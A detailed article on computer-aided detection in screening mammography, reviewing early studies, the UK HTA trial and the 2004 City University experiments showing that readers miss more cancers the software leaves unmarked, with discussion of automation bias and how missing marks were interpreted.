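# False-negative prompts from computer-aided detection in mammography

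## Computer-aided detection before 2004

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks, called prompts, on regions of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) that may show cancer, to help the person reading the image avoid overlooking them. When the software leaves a real cancer unmarked, the output is called a false-negative prompt. From 2004 on, researchers published experiments suggesting that false-negative prompts can do harm. People who read mammograms with CAD recognised fewer of the cancers it left unmarked than people who read the same mammograms without it. A similar worry applies to anyone who checks work by looking where a machine has pointed, including people who review an AI agent's work by looking where the agent has flagged doubts.

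### Screening and missed cancers

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have regular mammograms, often every two years. A case is one woman's set of images, usually two views of each breast. A reader, who may be a radiologist, a specially trained radiographer or a breast clinician, examines the case and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In American screening around 2000, only five or six of every thousand mammograms were from women diagnosed with breast cancer within the following year. Recall is much more common. DeVries counted 2,774 recalls among 55,916 women at one screening service, a rate of 5.0%, so most recalled women turn out not to have cancer.

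A reader's sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of normal cases that the reader does not recall. If five women in a thousand have cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% will recall four of the five, along with about 50 of the 995 healthy women. Both values fall within the ranges that Tejerina Bernal, Tejerina Bernal and colleagues (2012) give in *Breast Imaging*, which are 70 to 96% for the sensitivity of mammography and 90 to 95% for its specificity. They attribute the variation to the quality of the technique and the ability of the individual radiologist.

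Some cancers do not show on a mammogram, often because dense tissue hides them, and readers miss others that are visible. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) estimated in a press office briefing paper that for every 80 cancers that routine screening detected in the United States, readers missed another 20. The reader had overlooked the cancerous features in about half of those 20, and the features looked benign in the rest. Tejerina Bernal and colleagues report the same even split, and add that 30 to 70% of cancers diagnosed in a screening programme are visible on earlier mammograms that readers had judged normal.

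Working conditions partly explain why readers miss visible cancers. Each reader examines a very large number of films, nearly all of them normal, and Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) note in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* that both the volume and the rarity of cancer favour fatigue and loss of attention. Hindsight also inflates the count of "visible" cancers. When a woman develops an interval cancer (one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screen is due), reviewers can re-examine the earlier film. Sometimes the abnormality is plain even to a reviewer who does not know the outcome, but sometimes there is only a faint sign, which reviewers recognise mainly because they have the later film beside it. CAD was meant chiefly to detect the plain abnormalities that a tired reader had missed.

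### How the first commercial system worked

The first commercial system was the ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of Los Altos, California. FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record dates the approval to 26 June 1998. Mammograms were still on film, so the machine digitized each one with a laser scanner, and a computer searched the result for features associated with cancer. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes the hardware as a PC-based processor with a built-in neural network, and a reading station with a conveyor for the films, a light table and two monitors. The monitors displayed the images with markers on the suspicious areas.

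As the FDA described the procedure, the radiologist first examined the films in the usual way and only then turned on the ImageChecker's markers. The radiologist then returned to the original films, looked again at the marked places, and decided whether anything there had been missed and needed further tests. The radiologist did all the interpretation, since the software marked locations without assessing whether they showed cancer.

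Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, cite an earlier evaluation in which R2's system correctly marked around 90% of cancers and produced an average of 2.06 marks per case. At that rate, a thousand cases would carry about two thousand marks. With five or six cancers per thousand women, perhaps a dozen of those marks could lie on a cancer, even if the software marked every cancer in both views. A reader therefore spends nearly all of the second look dismissing marks.

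Alberdi and colleagues use the terms sensitivity and specificity for software as well as for readers, with adjusted definitions. CAD's sensitivity is the share of cancers that it correctly marks, and its specificity is the share of normal cases that it leaves unmarked. CAD can mark a cancer (a true positive) or fail to mark it (a false negative), and it can mark a normal case (a false positive) or leave it unmarked (a true negative).

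CAD can produce a false negative in two ways. It may place no mark anywhere on the case (an unmarked cancer), or it may mark only healthy tissue (an incorrectly marked cancer). CAD's output for an unmarked cancer looks the same as its output for a normal case that it has correctly left clear. The marks on an incorrectly marked cancer do prompt the reader to look at the films again, but in the wrong place.

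The protocol, in which readers examined the films before seeing the computer's marks, supported the belief that marks could add detections but not remove any. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) quotes the device label, on which R2 claimed that "the potential for missed lesions is not increased over routine screening mammography" so long as readers used the machine as labelled.

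The reasoning behind the belief is easy to write down. Let *p* be the probability that a reader recalls a particular cancer on the first look, and let *q* be the probability that the marks then persuade the reader to recall it after a first look that found nothing. With CAD, the probability of recall is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*,

which can never be smaller than *p*. On a false-negative prompt *q* is close to zero, and the reader does as well as before. But the formula holds only if *p* is the same number with CAD as without it, so readers who know that marks are coming must search as hard on the first look as readers who know that none are. It also requires that a suspicion from the first look stands, whether or not CAD has marked the spot. Both conditions are claims about how people behave, and most of the early studies of CAD took them for granted.

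### Early evidence of benefit

The FDA based its approval on an advisory panel's recommendation and on the manufacturer's clinical studies, in which reviewers examined more than 40,000 mammograms. According to the agency, the device raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. R2 Technology later reported, in AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities*, that the FDA had also approved a claim of a clinically significant reduction in missed cancers.

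Burhenne (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected the screening mammograms that had led to 1,083 biopsy-proved cancers at 13 facilities, together with the most recent earlier mammograms (427), on which readers might have missed the cancer. In retrospect, the cancer was visible on 286 of the 427 earlier films (67%). Panels of radiologists then reviewed these films blind, and by a statistical index of their judgements, 115 of the 427 (27%) had warranted recall. CAD correctly marked 89 of those 115 (77%). The study also tracked 14 radiologists, whose recall rate was 8.3% before CAD was installed and 7.6% afterwards, so the marks had not obviously caused many unnecessary recalls.

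Burhenne estimated the original readers' false-negative rate at 21% and concluded that prompting could have reduced it by 77%. This reduction is an upper limit because it assumes that readers would have acted on all 89 correct marks, which were scattered among the false ones. The study did not test this assumption by showing readers the marked films. The calculation also ignores any effect of prompting on the other 26 cancers, which had no correct mark.

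AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can't escape CAD-enhanced mammography* reported from a radiology meeting on Freer's one-year study of radiologists using CAD, which covered 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas. Freer and Ulissey published the study in 2001, comparing the radiologist's performance without and with CAD. With CAD, the number of cancers detected rose by 19.5% and the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. The share of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%, and the share of detected cancers that were early-stage rose from 73% to 78%.

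The study took place in everyday practice with ordinary patients, which makes it stronger evidence than a review of old films. But cancer is so rare in screening that a 19.5% rise among 12,860 women comes to perhaps ten tumours. The baseline may also be too low, because the radiologists made their "without CAD" decisions knowing that they would see the marks moments later. If that made them search a little less carefully, some cancers they would once have found unaided would be counted as found by CAD. This design cannot distinguish a real increase in detection from one that only makes up for less careful searching.

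Ciatto and colleagues ran a laboratory test in Italy with a system from another manufacturer, CADx Systems. They used 120 mammograms from the archives of the Florence screening programme that had originally been reported as negative. Thirty-one were from women who developed an interval cancer within two years. Eleven of these 31 mammograms showed a clear abnormality that the original reader should have caught, and the other 20 showed only minimal signs. Nineteen radiologists read the whole set without CAD, then read it again one to two weeks later with a paper printout of the CAD marks.

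With CAD, sensitivity across all readers rose from 32.2% to 42.1% (190 to 248 of 589 readings of cancers), while recalls of normal cases rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. The software had marked 10 of the 11 clear cancers but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs.

The way the team scored the second reading matters more than the headline result. They reasoned that CAD was supposed only to add recalls, so they counted a change of mind only when a reader had first passed a case as negative and then recalled a lesion that CAD had marked. If a reader suspected a cancer the first time but dropped the suspicion when reading with CAD, the scoring still counted the cancer as found.

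Ciatto and colleagues also reported the results that the rule had excluded. In 16 of the cancers, CAD had not marked the tumour. For these cancers, the 19 radiologists reported suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without CAD and 31 of 304 with it. Ciatto and colleagues wrote that a reader may discount an earlier suspicion when CAD does not mark the lesion, and that this might have happened in their study.

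The published gain was 58 readings (248 less 190), and the drop on cancers without a mark was 46. If the drop is counted, sensitivity with CAD was at most 202 of 589 readings, or 34.3%, barely above the 32.2% without it. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same film is unlikely to explain such a lopsided change, since it should raise some readings as well as lower others. Another possibility is that some radiologists thought their task was to judge the marks, because the reading with CAD always came second and they had had only a short demonstration of the software. The figures are only suggestive, since the study had a different purpose.

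### The UK trial

British screening programmes have two readers examine each mammogram, which is effective but takes a lot of scarce expertise. The Health Technology Assessment (HTA) programme, which commissions research for the National Health Service, funded a trial of whether CAD could reduce this workload, in the hope that a less qualified reader using CAD, particularly a radiographer, could replace the second radiologist. While the work was under way, Taylor wrote that American research provided good evidence that the algorithms were sensitive, but weaker evidence that they made radiologists more sensitive. For him, the open question was how the prompts would affect the decisions of people working in the UK programme.

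*Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of 50 readers at five English screening centres: 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians. The main experiment ran from January 2001 to July 2002 and used 180 cases, in three sets of 60. Of the 180 cases, 60 were cancers. Routine screening had detected 40 of them, and the other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists had classified on review as false negatives. A biopsy or a clear result at the next screening round had confirmed whether each case was cancer.

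Each reader read every case twice, once with the ImageChecker's prompts and once without, with at least a week between the two readings of a set. The order of the sessions was random for each reader, so practice could not systematically favour either condition, as it might have in Florence. According to Alberdi and colleagues, readers viewed the films on a standard roller viewer and also had a paper printout of the same images, which showed the prompts in the CAD condition. In an earlier training session, the organisers had told readers how often to expect prompts, shown them the kinds of case on which CAD tends to place bad prompts, and instructed them to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the prompts. Readers circled whatever looked suspicious, graded the risk, and chose one of four decisions: recall, discuss but probably recall, discuss but probably not recall, or no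 recall.

The study was unusually large for the field. Fifty readers each read 180 cases in two conditions, giving 18,000 readings, 6,000 of them of cancers. The comparison included changes of mind in both directions, so a suspicion that a reader abandoned with CAD counted against CAD.

Prompts made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 0.76 to 0.80 both with and without CAD. For specificity, it was 0.81 to 0.86 without CAD and 0.81 to 0.87 with it. The results also did not support promoting radiographers to second reader. The interval for their sensitivity was 0.71 to 0.81 unaided and 0.69 to 0.79 with prompts.

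The team then tested CAD on a set of cases more favourable to it. Between September 2002 and April 2003, 35 readers read 120 new cases, including 44 cancers. The cancers had each been missed by a film reader, and the team had given preference to those that CAD prompted. Sensitivity rose from 0.78 to 0.81 and specificity from 0.86 to 0.87, but both changes fell just short of statistical significance (the 95% interval for the change in sensitivity was −0.003 to 0.064). Taylor and colleagues also calculated that computer prompting would increase costs. They suggested that the system marked too many normal cases, that it was relatively poor at detecting the subtle cancers where readers most needed help, and that prompts could not help readers decide what a visible abnormality meant. They acknowledged that readers might make better use of the prompts with more experience.

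An unchanged average can mean that readers ignored the prompts, or that the prompts helped on some cancers and hurt about equally on others. The trial was not designed to distinguish between these possibilities. Alberdi and colleagues estimated that CAD failed to mark about 16 of the 60 cancers correctly, and each set of 60 cases contained only one or two cancers with no mark at all. These were too few to show how readers behave when the software is wrong. The same group therefore ran a follow-up experiment with many more such cancers, published in 2004, and later re-analysed the trial's data cancer by cancer.

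### The first warning

By then a laboratory study had given grounds for concern. In *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng, 2001), seven radiologists read 209 digitised mammograms on a screen. The images came from 120 cases and showed 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer). Each radiologist read them in five display modes. One mode had no cues, the study's term for CAD marks. The other four combined each of two cueing sensitivities (90% and 50%) with each of two false-cue rates (0.5 and 2.0 per image).

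Because the images stayed the same while the quality of the cues changed, the design could show how bad cues affect readers, which a trial of a single product cannot. Receiver operating characteristic analysis measured how well the radiologists told abnormal images from normal ones, whatever level of suspicion they required before acting. They performed significantly better with the most accurate cues (90% sensitivity, 0.5 false cues per image) than with none, and their performance fell as the cues got worse. When either the sensitivity or the specificity of the cues fell, they missed significantly more abnormalities in the areas without cues. The trends were consistent across all seven radiologists.

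R2's published figures put the ImageChecker close to the best of these modes, since its 2.06 marks per four-image case come to about 0.5 per image. But performance depends heavily on the cancers. On the interval cancers from Florence, the CADx system marked about half of the tumours and placed 1.06 marks per film, which approaches the worst mode. So a system could help readers with cancers they would mostly have found anyway and mislead them on difficult ones.

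In a companion paper, *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms*, Poller, Zheng and colleagues (2002) had one reader ignore every cued region and report suspicious findings elsewhere. The reader found 76% of the abnormalities in the mode without cues, and between 43% and 60% of the uncued abnormalities in the modes with cues. The study had a single reader doing a task that no clinic would ask for, and the abnormalities that a CAD scheme leaves uncued may be harder to see than the rest. Raising the number of false cues from 0.5 to 2 per image lowered detection in the uncued areas further, which is harder to explain this way because cues on healthy tissue do not make an uncued abnormality fainter. Zheng, Swensson and colleagues (2004), in *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses*, took the same approach to masses alone and covered both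 detection and classification.

Psychologists had been studying a similar problem in aviation. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran laboratory tasks resembling the monitoring of flight instruments, in which students worked with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to let such an aid's output replace one's own search or judgement. Povyakalo and colleagues note that researchers in aviation have documented situations in which operators make more errors with a computerised aid than without one. An omission error is a form of automation bias in which a person fails to act on a problem because the aid did not indicate it. Alberdi and colleagues, who brought the term into the debate about CAD, cite Skitka's work for the view that omission errors come from a decline in vigilance. In mammography, an omission error would be a reader's failure to recall a woman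 with a visible cancer because CAD had not marked it.

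## The 2004 experiment on cancers the software missed

Alberdi and colleagues at City University in London, who studied how people and computers fail together, followed up the HTA trial. They wanted to estimate the probability that a reader fails to recall a cancer when CAD has failed to mark it, which the trial could not provide. They did not set out to show that CAD does harm, and their first study had no comparison group. They added one only because the results surprised them.

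### Why the team wanted this probability

Reliability engineers use the failure rates of a system's components to predict how often the system will fail. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) treated the reader and the software as two components of one system, whose output is a decision to recall a woman or not. The system fails if a woman has cancer and the reader does not recall her.

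They did not want to assume that readers search in the same way when CAD is present, so they used an equation that does not depend on it:

*P*(reader fails) = *P*(reader fails | CAD succeeds) × *P*(CAD succeeds) + *P*(reader fails | CAD fails) × *P*(CAD fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", and CAD fails when it does not mark the cancer. The equation is true however readers react to the software. It helps in applying trial results to a clinic, where the mix of cases is different. An engineer who knows the separate probabilities for each type of cancer can recombine them for a new mix or for an improved version of the software.

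Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with an invented example in which readers using CAD miss 18.9% of cancers. If the software failed a tenth as often on easy cancers, the readers' miss rate would fall only to 18.7%, because readers recall most easy cancers whether CAD marks them or not. Difficult cancers make up only a tenth of the total, but the same improvement on them would lower the miss rate to 17.1%, because readers miss 90% of the difficult cancers that CAD fails to mark and 40% of those it marks.

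The difference between those two percentages shows how closely a reader's success correlates with the software's. Strigini and colleagues warned that a large difference does not prove that the software influences the reader. Some cancers are hard for anyone to see, and the reader and the software may both miss them for that reason alone.

### Study 1: reading with CAD

The team assembled a new set of 60 cases. Twenty readers from three UK screening centres took part: 12 radiologists, seven radiographers and one breast clinician. All had been in the trial, and they received the same instructions as before. Each reader went through the set once, with CAD's prompts, in a different random order.

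R2 Technology supplied the cases from a repository that it used to train its algorithm. The company had developed at least two newer versions of the algorithm since the trial began, so the team made sure that every case had the output of the version used in the trial.

The team wanted to include as many missed cancers as possible while having readers believe that the session was another round of the trial. Readers who noticed that CAD was failing more often might have changed how they used it. The trial's sets of 60 had contained between 15 and 25 cancers, and the team judged that it could include up to 30 without readers noticing the difference. It included ten correctly marked cancers, one fewer than the lowest number in any of the trial's sets, so that readers would see CAD succeed about as often as before. CAD had missed the other 20, marking only healthy tissue in eleven cases and nothing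 in nine. Its sensitivity on the new set was therefore 33%, compared with 65 to 73% on the trial's sets.

Readers recalled 52% of the cancers on average, and individual readers ranged from 27% to 70%. In the trial, readers with prompts had averaged 76%. Readers recalled 81% of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, 53% of those it had marked incorrectly and only 21% of those it had not marked. Two of the unmarked cancers were missed by all 20 readers.

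In a questionnaire afterwards, the team asked the readers how the new set compared with the trial's sets, and ten of the 20 replied. Eight thought that it contained the same proportion of cancers or a lower one, and eight thought that the cases were as easy to read or easier. Four thought that CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, although that proportion had roughly doubled. Five said that the prompts were more useful than in the trial because fewer of them were distracting. These replies suggest that the concealment worked on some readers, but they do not show that it worked on most, because half the readers did not reply and only four of the ten who did thought that the miss rate was unchanged.

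The manuscript gives contradictory figures for CAD's specificity. The team had meant to keep it at the trial's level, and the text gives it as 27%, but the table of cases lists 18 of the 30 normal cases as unmarked, which is 60%. The table is probably right, because its rows and columns add up and five readers noticed the drop in false marks. If so, 27 of the 60 cases had no marks, compared with between seven and 13 in each of the trial's sets. Unmarked cases would have been at least twice as common as these readers were used to, and a third of them were cancers.

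### Study 2: the same cases without CAD

CAD's failures might have misled the readers in Study 1, or the cancers might have been so hard to see that readers would have missed them anyway. The trial's data show how easily these two explanations can be confused. According to Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, readers using CAD in the trial missed 59% of the cancers it had failed to mark and 12% of those it had marked correctly. Without CAD, readers missed 57% and 14% of the same two groups of cancers, so nearly all of the difference between the groups was present even when readers could not see the marks.

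The team therefore asked 19 other readers to go through the same 60 cases without CAD. None had been in Study 1, although 11 had been in the trial. Six were radiologists, seven radiographers and six breast clinicians. They viewed the films in the same way as the first group, but recorded suspicious features on a blank diagram of the breasts instead of on a printed copy of the mammogram.

The table gives the share of correct decisions in each study. A correct decision means recalling a cancer case or not recalling a normal one.

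| Type of case | Number of cases | With CAD (Study 1) | Without CAD (Study 2) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers (sensitivity) | 30 | 52% | 68% | −16 |
| Correctly marked cancers | 10 | 81% | 90% | −9 |
| Incorrectly marked cancers | 11 | 53% | 66% | −13 |
| Unmarked cancers | 9 | 21% | 46% | −25 |
| All normal cases (specificity) | 30 | 90% | 86% | +4 |
| Marked normal cases | 12 | 92% | 87% | +5 |
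| Unmarked normal cases | 18 | 94% | 88% | +6 |

The 90% and 86% for all normal cases are too low to be consistent with the rows beneath them, since 92% and 94% cannot average to 90%. The manuscript does not explain the discrepancy, which is small and does not affect the results for cancers.

The cancers were difficult even without CAD. Readers in Study 2 recalled 68% of them, compared with the usual figure of around 80% in practice. Readers with CAD did much worse. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant overall and for the unmarked and incorrectly marked cancers separately, but not for the correctly marked cancers. Among normal cases, only the improvement on unmarked ones was significant.

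*Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, a 2005 conference abstract by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, exaggerates the main result. It gives the recall of unmarked cancers as 46% with CAD and 88% without. Both figures appear in the results of Study 2, where readers without CAD made correct decisions on 46% of unmarked cancers and 88% of unmarked normal cases. The abstract seems to have copied this row of results as if it compared the two studies. The correct figures are 21% with CAD and 46% without.

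### The cancers that may have been invisible

After Study 2, the team asked six of its most senior or experienced readers to judge how difficult the 30 cancers were. They knew the location and type of each cancer and could look at their own earlier decisions. They rated film quality and breast density, and estimated what proportion of readers would recall each cancer.

For seven of the cancers, at least three judges thought few or no readers would recall them. For five of those seven, at least two judges could not see the cancer even with a magnifying glass. At least two judges described one of the seven as visible but difficult. The team classed the other six as probably occult (not visible on a mammogram). Nearly all the judges rated these six as dense and very difficult, and most considered the films poor in all but one case.

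The judges' estimates correlated closely (0.84) with the number of readers who had recalled each cancer in Study 2. This is weaker support than it looks, because the judges had been readers in Study 2 and could see their earlier decisions.

When the team left out the six invisible cancers, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% without. It was 55% and 67% for incorrectly marked cancers, and 33% and 54% for unmarked cancers, so the largest gap fell from 25 points to 21. All three differences remained statistically significant, which is good evidence that the invisible cancers did not cause the whole effect.

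Subtracting the results for 24 cancers from those for all 30 shows that readers without CAD recalled the other six in about 45% of readings, and readers with CAD in about 19%. Both groups recalled far fewer of the normal cases. All 20 readers with CAD in Study 1 failed to recall two of the cancers, but six of the 19 readers without CAD recalled one of them and four recalled the other. Readers recalled these women too often for the cancers to have been completely invisible.

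The readers without CAD may have recalled these women for something other than the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues point out in a later handbook chapter, *Computer Aided Detection*, that this scoring method counts any recall of a woman with cancer as correct, even if the reader was suspicious of healthy tissue. In the HTA trial, about 13.5% of recalls of cancers were of this kind. Dense breasts and poor films could make them more common. Some of the six cancers may also have left a faint sign that unaided readers acted on and the judges later dismissed. In either case, the readers with CAD were much less willing to recall these women.

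The scoring may also hide some harm from incorrect marks. If a mark on healthy tissue leads a reader to recall a woman who has cancer, the recall is scored as correct even if the reader overlooked the cancer. The 13-point gap on incorrectly marked cancers could therefore understate how often readers with CAD overlooked the cancer.

### How much a few cancers can show

Four of the six probably invisible cancers were unmarked, so the comparison of 33% with 54% rests on only five cancers. The manuscript gives some idea of how the readers with CAD divided over them, although its text and table give different numbers of unmarked cancers. The text describes eight: one that 16 of the 20 readers recalled, and "the remaining seven", which no more than two readers recalled. The table lists nine, as does Alberdi and colleagues' 2005 account.

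The reported sensitivity implies a minimum number of recalls for the ninth cancer. Twenty readers each judged five cancers, making 100 decisions, so a sensitivity of 33% means 33 recalls. One cancer accounts for 16 of them. If three others drew at most two each, the remaining one must have drawn at least 11. Readers with CAD therefore recalled two of the five cancers fairly often and hardly ever recalled the other three. The team did not publish matching counts for Study 2, so the 21-point gap might be spread across all five cancers or come mostly from one or two.

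The statistical tests do not deal with this problem, because they must have used the variation between readers, not between cancers. The team used analysis of variance, which compares the difference between two groups with the variation inside each group as a ratio, *F*. A larger *F* is less likely to arise by chance. The team reported an *F* of 3.91 for specificity as not significant. With 39 readers as the units of analysis, *F* would have to exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. With the 1,170 separate decisions on normal cases as the units, the threshold would have been about 3.85, and 3.91 would have been significant.

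That choice rightly avoids treating 30 decisions by one person as if 30 people had made them. It also shows that, if chance had assigned readers to the groups, the assignment alone would be unlikely to produce such a gap. For unmarked cancers *F* was 22.82, which with 39 readers corresponds to a probability of roughly 0.00003. (The manuscript gives less than 0.000001, which is too small for that value of *F*.) But the test treats the set of cancers as fixed. A significant result therefore means that similar readers would probably show a similar gap on these films. It does not establish whether they would show one on other unmarked cancers.

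In a crude test that treats the cancers as the sample, the five visible cancers would not have given a significant result even if all five had shown the same direction of effect. If CAD made no difference, readers would be equally likely to do better or worse with it on each cancer. The chance of all five agreeing would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. With all nine unmarked cancers, the chance would be 0.4%.

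### Whether the two groups of readers were alike

Study 2 was not originally planned, so Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two conditions, though they wrote that they would have preferred to. They used new readers partly because few were available and partly because readers from Study 1 might have remembered the cases. They described the two groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 60% of the readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 32% of those without.

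The difference in professions is unlikely to explain the result. If radiologists are better readers, that difference should have favoured the group with CAD. Taylor and colleagues had also found no significant difference in sensitivity or specificity between the professions in the HTA trial. A difference in how readily the two groups recalled women is harder to rule out, since individual readers vary widely in this.

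The correctly marked cancers give some reason to suspect a general difference between the groups. CAD had pointed to each of these cancers, so readers with CAD should have done at least as well as readers without it, but they did nine points worse. This gap was not statistically significant, but there were only ten of these cancers. If it does reflect a general difference, the same difference explains part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers. Subtracting nine points leaves 16 that the missing marks might explain. The same subtraction leaves only four points for incorrectly marked cancers.

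Subtraction may still overstate the harm from missing marks. When readers already recall 90% of a set of cancers, the rate has little room to rise, so a general difference in readiness to recall changes it by fewer percentage points than it would for cancers that about half the readers recall. Comparing odds, the ratio of recalls to non-recalls, partly corrects for this. The odds of recall without CAD were 2.1 times those with CAD for correctly marked cancers, 3.2 times for all nine unmarked cancers, and 2.4 times for the five unmarked cancers that were probably visible. By this measure, the difference for those five was only slightly larger than for the correctly marked cancers.

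The readers with CAD also recalled fewer normal cases, which fits a group that was more reluctant to recall anyone. CAD could have caused that reluctance, since readers who saw so many blank cases may have become more relaxed about all the cases. Or the 20 readers may already have been more reluctant to recall women before they saw the set.

Alberdi and colleagues did not report a comparison that could have helped to separate these explanations. All 20 readers from Study 1 and 11 of the 19 from Study 2 had read the trial's 180 cases without CAD. If the Study 1 readers had recalled fewer cancers in those readings too, the difference would have existed before the follow-up began.

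### An unusually unreliable CAD

Half of the women in the follow-up had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and CAD had missed two thirds of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues acknowledged that these conditions might have produced the effect. They cited one study in which radiologists' judgements of lung disease changed with how common the disease was in the cases they saw, and another in which mammographers' accuracy on a test correlated poorly with their accuracy in the clinic.

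They replied that the number of cancers was unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because both had read the same set. This reasonably answers the objection that the set produced a false difference. But readers who expect many cancers may use CAD differently from readers who expect almost none. If so, the difference would not be the same size in a clinic.

The readers had learned in the trial that CAD was sensitive, and the team deliberately did not tell them that it would be much less sensitive on the new set, to avoid changing how they behaved. This makes the experiment more realistic in one respect, because a reader in a clinic also has no warning when CAD misses a cancer and also expects it to be right. Any readers who noticed the extra failures would presumably have relied on CAD less, which would have made the effect smaller. But the experiment cannot show how readers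 would adapt to software that failed this often in everyday use.

Alberdi and colleagues argued that their results, even if they did not reflect clinical practice, showed a way in which CAD might harm readers' decisions. They said people who design or assess such software should allow for it. To their knowledge, no one had reported these effects in the CAD literature before.

The HTA trial is a useful check on the size of the effect because the same readers saw each cancer with and without CAD. Their miss rate on the cancers that CAD had failed to mark correctly was 57% without it and 59% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The follow-up found larger losses in sensitivity, of 13 points on incorrectly marked cancers and 25 on unmarked ones. Most of the cancers that CAD missed in the trial had marks in the wrong place, so the trial is mainly evidence against the 13-point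 loss. It provides little evidence about unmarked cancers because it included only three to six of them. A 25-point loss on six cancers out of 60 would have lowered the trial's average sensitivity by only 2.5 points.

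## What readers took a missing mark to mean

ImageChecker marked most mammograms at least once, and readers in the trial complained that the false marks distracted them. The mammograms it left unmarked were usually normal. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) suggested that readers had therefore learned to take the absence of marks as a strong sign of a normal case, as if the software had checked the unmarked regions and found nothing wrong.

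### Two ways to miss an unmarked cancer

A reader who treats unmarked regions as cleared could miss a cancer through reduced search or downgrading. In reduced search, the reader looks less carefully where there is no mark and never notices the cancer. In downgrading, the reader notices a suspicious sign but decides it is probably harmless because CAD has not marked it. The early belief that marks could only add detections ruled out both errors by assuming that readers would search as hard with CAD as without it and would not dismiss a suspicion from their first look because a mark was missing.

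The reading procedure makes downgrading the simpler explanation. The trial's organisers told readers to examine the films before looking at the printout with the marks, so a reader who followed the instructions could not know during the first look whether a case had any. A reader would have had to look at the printout early to search unmarked cases less carefully than marked ones. A reader might also search every case less carefully, expecting to find anything missed by checking the marks afterwards. That reader would then find the cancers that were correctly marked but be more likely to miss the others.

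Readers can downgrade a finding even when they look at everything in the right order. Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter quotes the device label, which warned against this, saying that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had not marked it.

The chapter also describes a subtler form of downgrading that breaks no rule. Suppose a reader finds an ambiguous feature and would recall the woman to be safe if CAD were not available. Knowing that CAD will provide more information, the reader provisionally decides not to recall her and waits for the marks. If CAD has not marked the feature, the provisional decision stands. Using CAD has then prevented a recall, even though the reader never changed a decision from "recall" to "no recall". Alberdi and colleagues call this a change in the reader's decision threshold, and they doubt that instructions could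 prevent it.

Eye tracking could show whether CAD makes readers search less or downgrade abnormalities it leaves unmarked. *Computer-Aided Mammography* (Hartswood and Procter, 1999) describes Kundel, Nodine and Carmody's classification of the ways a radiologist fails to report a visible abnormality. In a search error, the abnormality never enters the radiologist's useful field of view. In a detection error, the radiologist looks at it too briefly. In a classification error, the radiologist looks long enough to recognize it but still does not report it. Reduced search should lead to more search and detection errors on unmarked cancers, and downgrading should lead to more classification errors. Researchers made these comparisons only later.

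Researchers could use fewer resources by having readers record every suspicious feature before they see the marks, then checking which features they drop. This would catch open downgrading but miss a reader who had already applied a stricter threshold.

The City University experiments did not record where readers looked or what they decided before seeing the marks, but the trial's paper forms showed which features readers had circled and how suspicious they found them. Alberdi and colleagues later analysed 5,839 of these forms and reported that readers using CAD were less likely to detect an unmarked cancer feature or to consider it malignant. Either mechanism could explain this result, because a reader may leave a feature uncircled whether they dismissed it or never saw it.

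The forms gave more information about features that CAD had marked. Readers rated many of these as more suspicious with CAD than without it, including features they had considered both times. The marks therefore affected how readers interpreted a feature as well as whether they noticed it. If a mark can raise suspicion of a feature the reader has already seen, a missing mark could plausibly lower it.

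### What readers said while they worked

Before the trial began, Mark Hartswood and Rob Procter of the University of Edinburgh had heard a radiologist interpret a missing mark this way. They were helping to develop PROMAM, another prompting system for UK screening. Its designers did not intend the presence or absence of a prompt to have any clinical significance. Three radiologists from a Scottish screening centre read 144 cases with PROMAM's prompts, rated each prompt, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

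One reader was considering some differences between the two breasts that PROMAM had not marked. She spoke of "the comfort factor" and took the missing prompt to mean "it's seen it and dismissed it". She already thought the differences were harmless, so the missing prompt reassured her about a decision she would probably have made anyway. She added that she might have wanted a prompt if the differences had been more striking.

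She may have credited the software with a judgement it did not make. PROMAM's algorithm for calcifications used a simple clustering rule. Harmless calcium in a blood vessel could trigger a prompt if it appeared as separate fragments, while similar calcium elsewhere in the same breast did not. This puzzled the radiologists because they expected the system to treat features alike if they had the same medical meaning. A prompt could be missing simply because some specks had not met the clustering rule.

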